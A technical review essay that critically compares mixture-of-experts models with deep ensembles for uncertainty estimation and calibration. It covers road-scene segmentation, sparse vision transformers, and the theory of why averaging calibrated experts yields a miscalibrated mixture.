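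The ambiguous images also seem to have been an easy test. The Brier scores that Pavlitska and colleagues plot for all methods range from roughly 0.04 to 0.12 on the familiar images and from 0.025 to 0.05 on the ambiguous ones. ECE and NLL follow a similar pattern. If the models make fewer mistakes per pixel on these supposedly unfamiliar scenes than on familiar ones, the distribution shift is not severe. In 2020, mIoU was lower on the ambiguous images, but mIoU counts a rare class as heavily as the road or the sky, while the Brier score averages over pixels. Pavlitskaya and colleagues themselves called their splits "rather artificial" and suggested that real applications would divide the data by country, weather or lighting.

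Gate entropy barely differed between the familiar and ambiguous images in any of the four designs. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the gate does not detect whether an image resembles its training data. This is plausible because the gate learned only to choose between two experts. Its training did not reward it for spreading its weight between both experts when neither was suitable, and an ambiguous road may still look more like a highway than a city street.

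They also report that gate entropy is better calibrated with simple gates than with class-wise ones. This result is hard to interpret because gate entropy measures how evenly a gate spreads its weight across experts, not how uncertain the label is. If a gate always gives one expert all the weight, its entropy is zero. When zero entropy is read as full confidence in the prediction, the calibration error equals the model's error rate, which is low for any accurate model. A gate that divides its weight equally between two identical experts would produce the same labels but appear badly calibrated. The difference between simple and class-wise gates may therefore come from how concentrated their weights are, and the result gives no reason to prefer simple gates as a source of warnings.

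### Corrupted images

Pavlitska and colleagues next tested a harsher kind of shift by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as speckle noise, blur and spatter, to the familiar images at five levels of severity. They tested only the mixture with a class-wise gate and no extra layer, which they chose because it was well calibrated on the ambiguous images. A class-wise gate allows only the stacked versions of predictive entropy and mutual information, so the results do not carry over to gate-weighted mutual information.

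The study measured how well each score separates accurate from inaccurate image patches at different thresholds. All values in the table are percentages. The two middle columns give the best value across thresholds, and the last column gives the area under the PAvPU curve.

| Score | Model | Peak p(accurate\|certain) | Peak p(uncertain\|inaccurate) | Area under PAvPU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
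| Predictive entropy | Dropout | 99.74 | 99.08 | 87.56 |
| Predictive entropy | Ensemble | 99.28 | 97.61 | 79.50 |
| Predictive entropy | Mixture | 98.48 | 100 | 78.95 |
| Mutual information | Dropout | 93.30 | 14.39 | 84.80 |
| Mutual information | Ensemble | 97.24 | 77.43 | 78.00 |
| Mutual information | Mixture | 96.18 | 100 | 93.18 |
| Expert variance | Mixture | 98.20 | 99.58 | 71.94 |

The mixture's mutual information has the largest area, 15 points above the ensemble's and 8 above dropout's. This is the strongest single result in favour of expert disagreement. With predictive entropy, however, dropout leads by more than 8 points, and the mixture is slightly behind even the weak ensemble. A team that chose predictive entropy, perhaps for its better calibration, would find no advantage in the mixture here.

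The area is also a questionable measure of a warning signal, because when most patches are accurate, a score can reach a high PAvPU by flagging almost nothing. Dropout has a larger area than the ensemble, 84.80 against 78.00, but at its best threshold, dropout's mutual information flagged only 14 per cent of inaccurate patches, while the ensemble's flagged up to 77 per cent.

For the same reason, a more accurate model has an advantage. The mixture segments the uncorrupted images much better than the ensemble, with an mIoU of 0.444 against 0.342, so part of its 15-point lead probably reflects better segmentation. Pavlitska and colleagues don't report patch accuracy, so the size of that part is unknown. The PAvPU surplus, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would have made the comparison fairer.

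The peaks add little, because any score can catch all the errors if the threshold is low enough to flag every patch. This makes a value near 100 for p(uncertain|inaccurate) easy to reach. The mixture also reached a PAvPU of 100 per cent with both predictive entropy and mutual information. That would normally mean that one threshold separated accurate and inaccurate patches perfectly, but the researchers explain that such peaks occur at thresholds where very few pixels are inaccurate or very few are certain. They also write that the mixtures had the highest peaks on the conditional measures, but dropout and the ensemble both did better than the mixture on p(accurate|certain) when all three used predictive entropy.

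The researchers read the threshold curves as showing that expert variance performed best of the mixture's scores at every level of severity, but its area, 71.94, is the smallest of all seven rows. Both may be true if expert variance does well at some useful thresholds and badly at the rest. The researchers don't discuss the difference, so it would be premature to call expert variance the best score under corruption.

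Calibration often favored the ensemble, even though the large area for mutual information favored the mixture. With predictive entropy, the ensemble often had lower ECE and Brier scores on the corrupted images than the mixture did. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the metrics, saying that the mixture's scores are better at identifying errors while the ensemble's confidence is closer to its overall accuracy. This is possible because ranking and calibration are separate properties, but the areas depend on accuracy and on the scale of the scores, so they are not clear evidence of better ranking.

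The ensemble may also be better calibrated simply because averaging can lower its confidence. Suppose the urban expert gives a pixel in a city a 0.96 probability of being pavement, and the highway expert gives it 0.2. The plain average is 0.58, while a gate that puts 0.95 of the weight on the urban expert produces 0.92. On clear images the gate's confidence is probably justified. If heavy blur then reduces accuracy on such pixels to 60 per cent, the average is almost perfectly calibrated and the mixture is far too confident. An ensemble that is underconfident on clear images can therefore appear well calibrated on degraded ones, even if its confidence does not respond to the degradation.

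### Overlapping experts on Cityscapes

The highway–urban split allowed only two experts, so Pavlitska and colleagues tested larger numbers on Cityscapes, a dataset of city street scenes. Each expert trained on 20,000 roughly annotated images and then on 2,000 finely annotated ones. The experts differed in their starting weights for the second stage but learned from the same kind of data, so they did not specialise. The mixtures used a simple gate with the extra convolutional layer, and the ensembles averaged the experts with equal weights.

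| Method, with predictive entropy | mIoU | ECE | MCE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with dropout | 0.641 | 0.018 | 0.222 | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| Ensemble, 2 members | 0.640 | 0.017 | 0.208 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| Ensemble, 5 members | 0.640 | 0.017 | 0.207 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| Ensemble, 10 members | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.215 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| Mixture, 2 experts, gate weights | 0.628 | 0.019 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.159 |
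| Mixture, 5 experts, gate weights | 0.627 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.050 | 0.163 |
| Mixture, 10 experts, gate weights | 0.635 | 0.019 | 0.229 | 0.048 | 0.157 |

The ensembles are slightly ahead of the mixtures on almost every measure, including accuracy. The differences are tiny, often 0.001 or 0.002, and the table has no confidence intervals, so the safest reading is that the gate brought no benefit. This makes sense, because a gate helps only when the experts have different strengths. Even the single network with dropout did about as well as the mixtures.

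Adding experts hardly helped. Going from two to five made the mixture slightly worse on every measure except MCE, and going to ten brought it back to about where it started. Pavlitska and colleagues write that ensembles gained more from extra members, but with predictive entropy the ensembles hardly changed either. Expert variance was an exception, as its ECE fell from 0.047 to 0.040 and its NLL from 0.217 to 0.188 when the number of experts grew from two to ten, though its MCE rose from 0.434 to 0.496. Even with ten experts, it remained well behind predictive entropy.

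### The mutual-information rows

The results for mutual information on Cityscapes look quite different.

| Method, with mutual information | ECE | MCE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 2 members | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.588 |
| Ensemble, 5 members | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.504 |
| Ensemble, 10 members | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.423 |
| Mixture, 2 experts, gate weights | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.876 |
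| Mixture, 5 experts, gate weights | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.874 |
| Mixture, 10 experts, gate weights | 0.069 | 0.395 | 0.071 | 0.673 |

In four of these rows, ECE, MCE and Brier score are identical to three decimal places. This suggests that all the confidences fell into one bin, which would put each metric close to the error rate. If so, the ensembles mislabelled about 7.1 per cent of pixels and the smaller mixtures about 7.5 per cent, which fits their mIoU values of 0.640 and 0.628.

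The NLL supports this reading. If wrong pixels account for nearly all of the two-member ensemble's NLL, each adds 0.588/0.071 = 8.3 on average, which corresponds to a predicted error probability of about 0.00025. The same calculation gives less than 0.00001 for the two-expert mixture, as expected if gate weighting shrinks mutual information further.

The results for ten experts fit as well, since MCE jumps to 0.395 while ECE and Brier score hardly change. A few lower-confidence pixels in their own bin would be enough to cause this, so the jump need not mean that the ten-expert mixture is meaningfully worse calibrated.

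Pavlitska and colleagues give no formula for converting their scores into confidences, so the single-bin explanation is an inference from the pattern of the numbers. If it is right, these rows reflect the models' accuracy and the scale of mutual information, and cannot show whether mutual information is a good signal. Assigning every pixel a 7.1 per cent chance of error would have given a Brier score of 0.071 × 0.929 = 0.066, better than mutual information achieved. The same problem may have contributed to mutual information's poor calibration on A2D2. Fitting the scores to error rates on held-out images would have removed that problem.

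### How far the results support the claims

The study's statements about calibration are inconsistent. In the abstract, Pavlitska and colleagues write that mixtures yield "well-calibrated" estimates and that more experts can improve calibration further. On the ambiguous images, the mixtures beat the ensemble on every calibration metric except MCE. But the conclusion describes the mixtures' ECE and Brier scores on out-of-distribution data as "comparable or slightly worse", probably referring to the corrupted images, where the ensemble often did better. The researchers are most cautious when discussing Cityscapes, where they concede that the mixtures were worse calibrated overall and that adding experts does not straightforwardly help.

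According to the abstract, mixtures also give more reliable estimates than ensembles on out-of-distribution data, as judged by the threshold measures. Those measurements come from corrupted versions of the familiar road images, and the study has no corresponding results for the ambiguous scenes. Heavy corruption can reasonably be called a distribution shift, but it tests whether a model's uncertainty rises on degraded images, not whether it rises on kinds of road missing from the training data.

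Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that mixtures could detect anomalies or unfamiliar inputs. They did not measure how well any score separates ambiguous images from familiar ones, for example with AUROC. The only direct comparison they describe, for gate entropy, was negative, and the disagreement rates from 2020 give little reason to expect that expert variance would do better on these images. They also did not test whether disagreement improves error predictions that already use the mixture's own confidence. That is probably the most important missing experiment for anyone deciding whether to compute these scores.

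All of this evidence comes from daytime-style road segmentation with one expert architecture per experiment.

The group has since extended model-level mixtures to object detection in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026). In a very different field, *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* tests a mixture that predicts how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins. On molecules with unfamiliar core structures, intervals based on raw expert disagreement contained the true value only 48 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. Monte Carlo dropout did worse, at 16 per cent. Rescaling the disagreement with held-out data raised its coverage to 91 per cent, so the raw scores were on the wrong scale here too.

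The comparison with ensembles is the weakest part of the case for mixtures. On A2D2, mixtures were compared with an average of two specialists, one of which was nearly useless on half the test images. The Cityscapes ensembles were much closer to standard deep ensembles because their members were trained on the same task with the same kind of data, and the mixtures had no advantage over them.

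## How mixtures compare with deep ensembles

The main road-scene experiments used an equal-weight average of two specialists, not a deep ensemble. A fair comparison would use a deep ensemble whose members were trained from separate random initializations, and would give the mixture and the ensemble the same training data, number of members and compute.

No comparison involving specialists can meet all of these conditions, because each road-scene expert trained on half of the images, while each member of a deep ensemble would train on all of them. For the same number of passes through the data, training two ensemble members takes about twice as much compute as training two specialists, not counting the gate. If a study holds total compute equal, the ensemble's members get only half as many passes.

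*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) recommends matching compute where possible, because much of ensembles' apparent advantage comes from training several networks. It also cites evidence that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. A fair comparison of ECE would therefore apply the same correction, such as temperature scaling, to every model.

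Allingham and colleagues measured how much separate random starts matter by comparing two kinds of two-member ensembles of image models. In one, both members started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in their fine-tuning. In the other, each member had its own pre-training run. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the members' predictions was 0.073 with shared pre-training and 0.214 with separate pre-training. Two separately pre-trained networks also had a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than four networks from a shared start, 0.588 against 0.607. A study that builds its ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one network therefore understates what a deep ensemble can do.

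### How deep ensembles became the standard

When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2016, the main alternatives were Bayesian neural networks, which estimate a distribution over a network's weights and are harder to train. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) summarises the 2016 finding that an ensemble of five clearly improved on a single network and that going beyond ten members brought little more.

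In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, which tested models under distribution shift, ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration better than the other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, as the images became more distorted. Gillis and Trappenberg give an explanation that they credit to Fort and colleagues. Networks with different random starts settle on different solutions, separated by regions of weight space where the training loss is high. Dropout passes stay close to one solution, so their predictions vary less.

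Recent papers still rate deep ensembles highly. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as the empirical state of the art for large models, despite the training and storage they require. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) calls them the strongest practical baseline, and Gillis and Trappenberg call them the "de facto gold standard". These assessments mostly repeat the findings of older benchmarks, and newer methods have caught up on some tasks. For detecting inputs unlike the training data, Gillis and Trappenberg give their top rating to some methods that run one network once and measure how far an input lies from that data.

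A comparison in *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software framework for uncertainty methods, also had mixed results. On the Adiac dataset, a deep ensemble had an expected calibration error of 6.7 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for a "packed" ensemble, which fits several smaller networks into one. But the packed ensemble had a lower false positive rate (36 per cent, compared with 41 per cent) and used a quarter of the computation.

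Gillis and Trappenberg's comparison of methods doesn't include mixtures of experts, so the evidence on them has to come from individual studies.

### Sparse mixtures for images

Allingham and colleagues studied transformers that divide an image into patches. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every patch passes through the same blocks. In the mixture, a few of the last layers have 32 experts each, and a router selects a small number of those experts for each patch. They pre-trained networks of several sizes on about 300 million images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet and smaller datasets.

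The mixtures classified images more accurately but had worse ECE. At the "base" size, a mixture with two experts per patch mislabelled 16.8 per cent of ImageNet test images, against 18.7 per cent for the dense network, but its ECE was 0.033 against 0.022. Allingham and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and tested how well they could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets, such as photographs of house numbers. The mixtures did better on this test at every size but one.

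Allingham and colleagues conclude that dense networks are better at estimating the scale of uncertainty and mixtures are better at ranking inputs by it. This is plausible, but the ECE test concerned errors on familiar classes, while the detection test concerned images from outside those classes. A more direct test would compare how well both kinds of model rank their own errors on the same images. If the conclusion is right, the mixtures' weakness is easier to fix, because temperature scaling can correct the scale.

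Neither result tests expert disagreement, because an ordinary sparse mixture makes only one prediction per image.

Averaging several networks helped mixtures about as much as it helped dense networks. This held for NLL, ECE, foreign-input detection and robustness to shift, although larger ensembles of the smallest models sometimes had worse ECE or detection. A mixture of experts therefore doesn't replace an ensemble of networks.

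A single mixture with eight experts per patch had an NLL of 0.635 and an ECE of 0.028. A pair of mixtures, each with one expert per patch, did better on both measures (0.620 and 0.023) and took slightly less compute to fine-tune. However, pre-training had used two experts per patch, and this mismatch may have hurt the eight-expert model. When Allingham and colleagues removed the mismatch in a test on small models, adding experts per patch improved the likelihood more per unit of compute than adding networks did.

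### Reading the selected experts as separate predictions

A layer that selects two experts produces two outputs for each patch. Allingham and colleagues tested whether a sparse mixture therefore already contains a small ensemble. Normally, the last mixture layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its routing weight and adds the results. In their variant, the layer keeps the weighted outputs separate, and each one leads to its own class distribution.

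The researchers fine-tuned this variant to make each prediction accurate on its own, and averaged the predictions for the evaluation. This made the test more favourable than taking separate predictions from a mixture that had learned to use only the sum of its experts' outputs.

| Experts per patch | Divergence between predictions | Error, separate predictions | Error, ordinary mixture | ECE, separate predictions | ECE, ordinary mixture |
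|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 17.16% | 16.76% | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 17.39% | 16.70% | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 17.50% | 16.72% | 0.021 | 0.028 |

The predictions were nearly identical. With two experts, their divergence was about a seventh of the 0.214 measured between separately pre-trained networks, and it shrank further with more experts. One likely reason is that the predictions share almost the whole network and differ only in what one expert adds near the end. The routing weight also scales that contribution, so the third or fourth expert may change the hidden vector very little.

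ECE improved, but the error rate rose. With a divergence as low as 0.005, averaging the predictions hardly changes them, so ECE probably improved because of the different fine-tuning.

Even such small disagreements could work well for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, because a ranking doesn't depend on scale. Allingham and colleagues didn't test this, so their result shows that the selected experts make a poor ensemble, but not that disagreement between the experts is useless as a warning of errors.

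### Splitting the experts into groups

To get diverse predictions from one network, Allingham and colleagues changed its mixture layers in two ways. **Partitioning** divides the 32 experts into two groups of 16, each with its own router. **Tiling** copies each patch's hidden vector just before the first mixture layer and sends one copy to each group. The copies go through the remaining layers separately, and the network averages the two resulting class distributions. Both copies use the same parameters except in the expert groups and their routers.

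Neither tiling nor partitioning was enough alone. With tiling only, both copies could choose the same experts, and the divergence between their predictions was 0.000. The network with only partitioning made a single prediction, and its ECE of 0.034 was no better than the ordinary mixture's. The diversity depended on each group having its own parameters. When the groups shared eight experts, the divergence fell from 0.198 to 0.122 and ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.021.

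The table compares base-size models on ImageNet. Compute is the amount needed for fine-tuning, relative to the dense network.

| Model | Compute | Error | NLL | ECE | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 1.0 | 18.65% | 0.688 | 0.022 | – |
| Mixture, 2 experts per patch | 1.2 | 16.76% | 0.638 | 0.033 | – |
| Mixture, 4 experts per patch | 1.5 | 16.70% | 0.636 | 0.034 | – |
| Split mixture, 1 expert from each group | 1.4 | 16.70% | 0.622 | 0.018 | 0.217 |
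| Split mixture, 2 experts from each group | 1.7 | 16.49% | 0.612 | 0.013 | 0.198 |
| Two mixtures, shared pre-training | 2.1 | 16.44% | 0.620 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Two mixtures, separate pre-training | 2.1, plus a second pre-training run | 15.74% | 0.588 | 0.017 | 0.214 |

The split mixture takes about a tenth more compute than an ordinary mixture that uses the same number of experts per patch. It adds no parameters and can start from an existing mixture, but it needs fine-tuning. The second copy of each hidden vector also takes memory, an increase that Allingham and colleagues put at 12.5 per cent of the memory for intermediate results in the "large" network.

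Any sparse mixture needs much more storage than a dense network. In one comparison of base-size models, the dense network had 100.5 million parameters and the mixture had 393.3 million. Four dense networks would need about as much storage as that mixture, but more than three times as much compute to fine-tune.

The two halves of the split mixture differed in their predictions as much as two separately pre-trained networks did, but averaging them gave a less accurate result. Each half was a weaker model, with an NLL of about 0.67 or 0.68 by itself, against 0.64 for each separate network. The split mixture's diversity also didn't reliably improve detection of foreign images. At the smaller sizes, it was worse at this than the ordinary mixture, and sometimes worse than the dense network. The design with the most disagreement had the best ECE here, but it was not the best at detection.

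### Mixtures of whole networks as diverse ensembles

In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Improving Deep Ensembles for Better Deep Uncertainty Quantification*, Petrulionyte (2021) studied mixtures as a way to make ensembles more diverse. Each expert was a complete image classifier. The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs, in both original and shifted (for example, rotated) versions.

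The experts became highly diverse and each specialised in part of the data, but the mixture was poorly calibrated, much like a single network. We would expect this if the gate gives one expert nearly all the weight for each input.

Petrulionyte tried to correct this by making the gate uncertain. One version left dropout on in the gate. Another used a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell-shaped distribution around the gate's trained parameters and can be added after training. With either gate, the experts stayed specialised while the mixture's confidence changed, and such mixtures came close to deep ensembles in calibration on shifted data.

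This result is more encouraging for model-level mixtures than the road-scene study's, because the comparison was with true deep ensembles. But the mixtures only matched the ensembles. Petrulionyte reports serious difficulties in training the mixtures, especially on more complex data, and concludes that the method needs more work to be competitive.

### Does ensemble disagreement add information?

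In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) dispute an assumption behind the comparison so far, that deep ensembles estimate uncertainty well because their members disagree.

They use the same variance split as Sale and colleagues, but weight the members equally and sum over the classes. An ensemble's uncertainty is then its members' average uncertainty plus the variance between their predictions, which measures their disagreement.

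If disagreement is a separate sign of unfamiliar data, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the members' average uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. But among images with the same average uncertainty, it was almost the same for shifted and familiar ones, so it added little information about the shift beyond that average. The remaining differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

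For the Brier score, the variance among an ensemble's members equals the gap between their average score and the ensemble's, so it measures how much averaging helps. A larger network can bring similar gains. One wider network had the same Brier score as an ensemble of four small networks, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 between their gains.

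Across many networks, performance on familiar data largely predicted performance on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, so they were no more robust than their performance on familiar data would predict, even when they combined different architectures.

Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model, because it isn't always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble. But they object to treating disagreement as something only an ensemble can provide.

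The objection may not fully apply to mixtures of specialists, which Abe and colleagues didn't test. An expert can be confidently wrong outside its domain, so two experts can disagree strongly while both have low uncertainty. To check whether this extra disagreement points to errors, a team can group labelled inputs by the experts' average uncertainty and see whether, within each group, errors are more common where the experts disagree more.

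### When averaging removes the disagreement

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, raises a different problem. Suppose that half of a large set of networks give a pixel a pavement probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information between the label and the choice of network is 0.368 nats. If we first average the networks in random pairs, many pairs contain one of each kind and predict 0.5, so the mutual information between the label and the choice of pair is only 0.184. For random groups of four, it is 0.087. The networks disagree as much as before, but most of that disagreement is now inside the groups, where comparing group averages can't detect it.

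Kirsch observed this in 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the networks were combined into larger groups, from single networks to two groups of twelve, the mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell sharply and became worse at distinguishing them from CIFAR-10 images. The drop in AUROC looked small but was, according to Kirsch, as large as the difference between leading methods and simple baselines such as entropy.

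This result suggests that disagreement is more useful than Abe and colleagues concluded, but both findings may be right. Their shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, while the house numbers in Kirsch's experiment belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Disagreement could help detect objects from unfamiliar classes but add little for harder pictures of familiar ones. However, Kirsch didn't hold the members' average uncertainty constant, so the experiment doesn't directly answer Abe and colleagues' objection.

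Kirsch also suggests that wide networks behave like ensembles because they average over many internal parts. In ensembles of ten networks that classify digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, and their disagreement was close to that of a normal ensemble. This is consistent with a hidden ensemble but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove there is one. Results from larger vision models were mixed.

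In the digit experiment, mutual information shrank as width increased, but it still ranked images well enough that detection of foreign images improved slightly. Replacing a mixture's experts with larger ones could therefore make a fixed threshold useless, even if the score still ranks inputs well.

### When each choice is reasonable

If a team already runs a model-level mixture with soft routing, disagreement scores take little extra compute and are worth testing against the mixture's own confidence. A mixture is also a reasonable choice when the data fall into clear domains and specialists improve accuracy.

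If a team is building a new system mainly for its uncertainty estimates and can pay for about five separate training runs, there is better evidence for a deep ensemble than for a mixture. A larger single network with temperature scaling and the same total compute as the ensemble is worth trying first. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that it may do as well under moderate distribution shift, and the team would have only one model to maintain.

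For a sparse transformer, the simplest option is to fine-tune several copies and average their predictions, if there is enough compute to run them all. If there isn't, splitting the experts into groups gives much of the calibration benefit for far less compute. Splitting is a poor choice for a small model whose main task is to recognise inputs unlike its training data, because the ordinary mixture did better there. Separate pre-training gave the best results in the comparison, but few teams that use a large pre-trained model have the resources to repeat its pre-training.

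## Why calibrated experts can form a miscalibrated mixture

Calibrating each expert before combining them can make a mixture's probabilities more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the mixture will be calibrated. The average of two calibrated experts can be miscalibrated even on familiar data. Distribution shift can also make a calibrated mixture unreliable without changing what any expert outputs for a given input.

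### Averaging without any shift

Suppose a city expert and a highway expert have equal weights, and each gives every pixel a pavement probability of 0.8 or 0.4. The four combinations of probabilities are equally common.

| City expert | Highway expert | Mixture's output | Pixels that are pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |

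Each expert is calibrated, but the mixture is not. When the city expert outputs 0.8, half of the pixels are of a kind that is always pavement and half are of a kind that is pavement 60 per cent of the time, which averages to 80 per cent. The same calculation gives 40 per cent for an output of 0.4. The mixture, however, outputs 0.8 for pixels that are always pavement and 0.4 for pixels that are pavement only 20 per cent of the time.

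The experts have different evidence, so when both give a label a high probability, the combined probability should be higher than either one. An average can't reflect this, because it never exceeds the highest probability in it. Each expert labels 70 per cent of the pixels correctly with an average confidence of 0.70, while the mixture labels 75 per cent correctly with an average confidence of 0.65.

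Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why an ensemble's confidence can differ from its accuracy even when its members are calibrated. An ensemble's confidence in its label is never higher than the average of its members' confidences in their own labels. If the members and the ensemble were all calibrated on the same groups of inputs, each one's confidence would equal its accuracy, so the ensemble could be no more accurate than its average member. An ensemble of calibrated members that is more accurate than its average member is therefore underconfident.

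Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one has nonzero weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1.

For two classes and fixed weights, the reason takes only a few lines. Let y be 1 if a pixel is pavement and 0 if it isn't, let p_e be expert e's pavement probability, and let p̄ = Σ_e w_e p_e be the mixture's output. E stands for the average over all pixels. Among pixels to which a calibrated expert gives the same probability, the average of y equals that probability, so

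E[p_e · y] = E[p_e²]

Multiplying by the weights and summing over the experts gives E[p̄ · y] = Σ_e w_e E[p_e²]. If the mixture were calibrated too, E[p̄ · y] would also equal E[p̄²]. The difference between the two is

E[p̄ · (y − p̄)] = E[Σ_e w_e (p_e − p̄)²]

The right-hand side is the average gate-weighted variance between the experts. If experts with positive weight ever differ, it is positive and the mixture can't be calibrated. In the example, each expert differs from the mixture by 0.2 on half of the pixels, so the average variance is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02.

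Over the whole dataset, disagreement between calibrated experts therefore determines how miscalibrated their average is by this measure, but it doesn't show which pixels have the wrong probabilities. In the example, the mixture's probabilities are wrong at exactly the pixels where the experts agree.

Mixtures that predict a number have a similar problem. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) works through a case with three equally weighted forecasts whose variances average 3.5. Disagreement raises the variance of the combined forecast to about 4.16, but the expected squared error of its mean is only 2.83. In this case, including disagreement made the stated uncertainty less accurate.

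When experts are overconfident, as neural networks often are, their average can be better calibrated than they are, according to work by Hora cited in the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Averaging lowers confidence, which harms calibration if the experts are already calibrated but partly corrects overconfidence.

Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate the average by passing it through a flexible curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. In the example, a suitable curve would raise 0.8 towards 1, lower 0.4 towards 0.2 and leave 0.6 almost unchanged. The curve would stay accurate if the four combinations became more or less common, because all the pixels with a given output have the same chance of being pavement, a property most mixtures lack.

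### What calibrating the experts first achieves

Calibrating experts before combining them is still useful if their confidences are on different scales. *MOCAE* (Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues, 2023) combined three object detectors, each of which draws boxes around objects and gives every box a confidence. The mixture pools the boxes without a gate, and where several overlap, its simplest version keeps the one with the highest confidence.

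Without calibration, the most confident of the three detectors supplied 96.5 per cent of the final boxes, although it had the lowest average recall, which measures how completely and precisely a detector finds objects. The mixture's average recall was 59.7, below the 60.8 and 61.1 that the other two detectors achieved alone. After calibration with isotonic regression, every detector supplied at least a quarter of the boxes and the mixture's average recall rose to 62.3. Oksuz and colleagues found that 500 labelled images were enough to calibrate each detector.

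Calibrating the detectors made their mixture more accurate, as intended. Calibration may also help a gated average, because an overconfident expert can pull the average too far towards its own prediction. But even when each expert contributes fairly, the combined probability can still be incorrect.

### Why hard routing is more stable

*Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) studies how changes in the data affect calibration. Its theory assumes that every expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives, so any remaining miscalibration comes from how the gate combines the experts.

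With hard routing, the mixture outputs the selected expert's probability. If the city and highway experts are each calibrated on the pixels they receive, 80 per cent of the pixels to which each expert gives 0.8 are pavement. Any mix of these two groups is also 80 per cent pavement, so an output of 0.8 would still be calibrated if the car went from driving half its time in cities to nine tenths.

More generally, calibration holds under any shift that keeps the label frequency fixed for each pair of expert and predicted probability, even if the shift changes how often the gate picks each expert, how often each probability occurs and what the images look like. Calibration is no longer guaranteed in a city where pavements have the same dark asphalt as roads, because that would change how often an expert is right at a given probability.

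This result requires calibrating each expert, not just the final output. Suppose pixels with an output of 0.8 are pavement 90 per cent of the time if they come from the city expert and 70 per cent if they come from the highway expert. With equal numbers from each, the mixture looks calibrated. If the highway expert's share rises to 80 per cent, the true rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74.

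### How errors cancel under soft routing

With soft routing, the output depends on every expert's probability and every gate weight. Wong and colleagues call this full set of numbers a configuration. Many configurations can produce the same output, and the true label frequency may differ from one configuration to another.

Suppose two configurations of expert outputs both give a mixture probability of 0.6 for pavement. In the first, both experts output 0.6, and 80 per cent of the pixels are pavement. In the second, the experts output 0.9 and 0.3 with equal weights, and only 40 per cent are pavement. If the two configurations are equally common in the training data, the true pavement rate at an output of 0.6 is 0.6. If new data contain them in a ratio of 20 to 80, the rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

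The pixels within each configuration, the experts and the gate have not changed. The mixture was calibrated only because two errors cancelled, and they no longer cancel after the shift.

Wong and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 gives the size of this effect for any shift that changes how common the configurations are but not the label frequency within each one. Consider all inputs with output p. Let π(s) be the share with configuration s in the training data, and let m(s) be the true label frequency for that configuration. Let a(s) be the configuration's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data.

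The new share of each configuration is its old share times a(s), rescaled so that the shares add up to one:

π_new(s) = a(s) π(s) / Σ_t a(t) π(t)

Here t runs over all the configurations with output p. The new label frequency at this output is the average of m(s) with these new shares. Subtracting p gives the calibration gap:

gap(p) = Σ_s a(s) π(s) (m(s) − p) / Σ_s a(s) π(s)

In the example, the first configuration falls from 50 to 20 per cent, so its a(s) is 0.4, and the second rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so its a(s) is 1.6. The numerator is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.6 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.12, and the denominator is 1. The true rate is therefore 0.48, which is 0.12 below the output.

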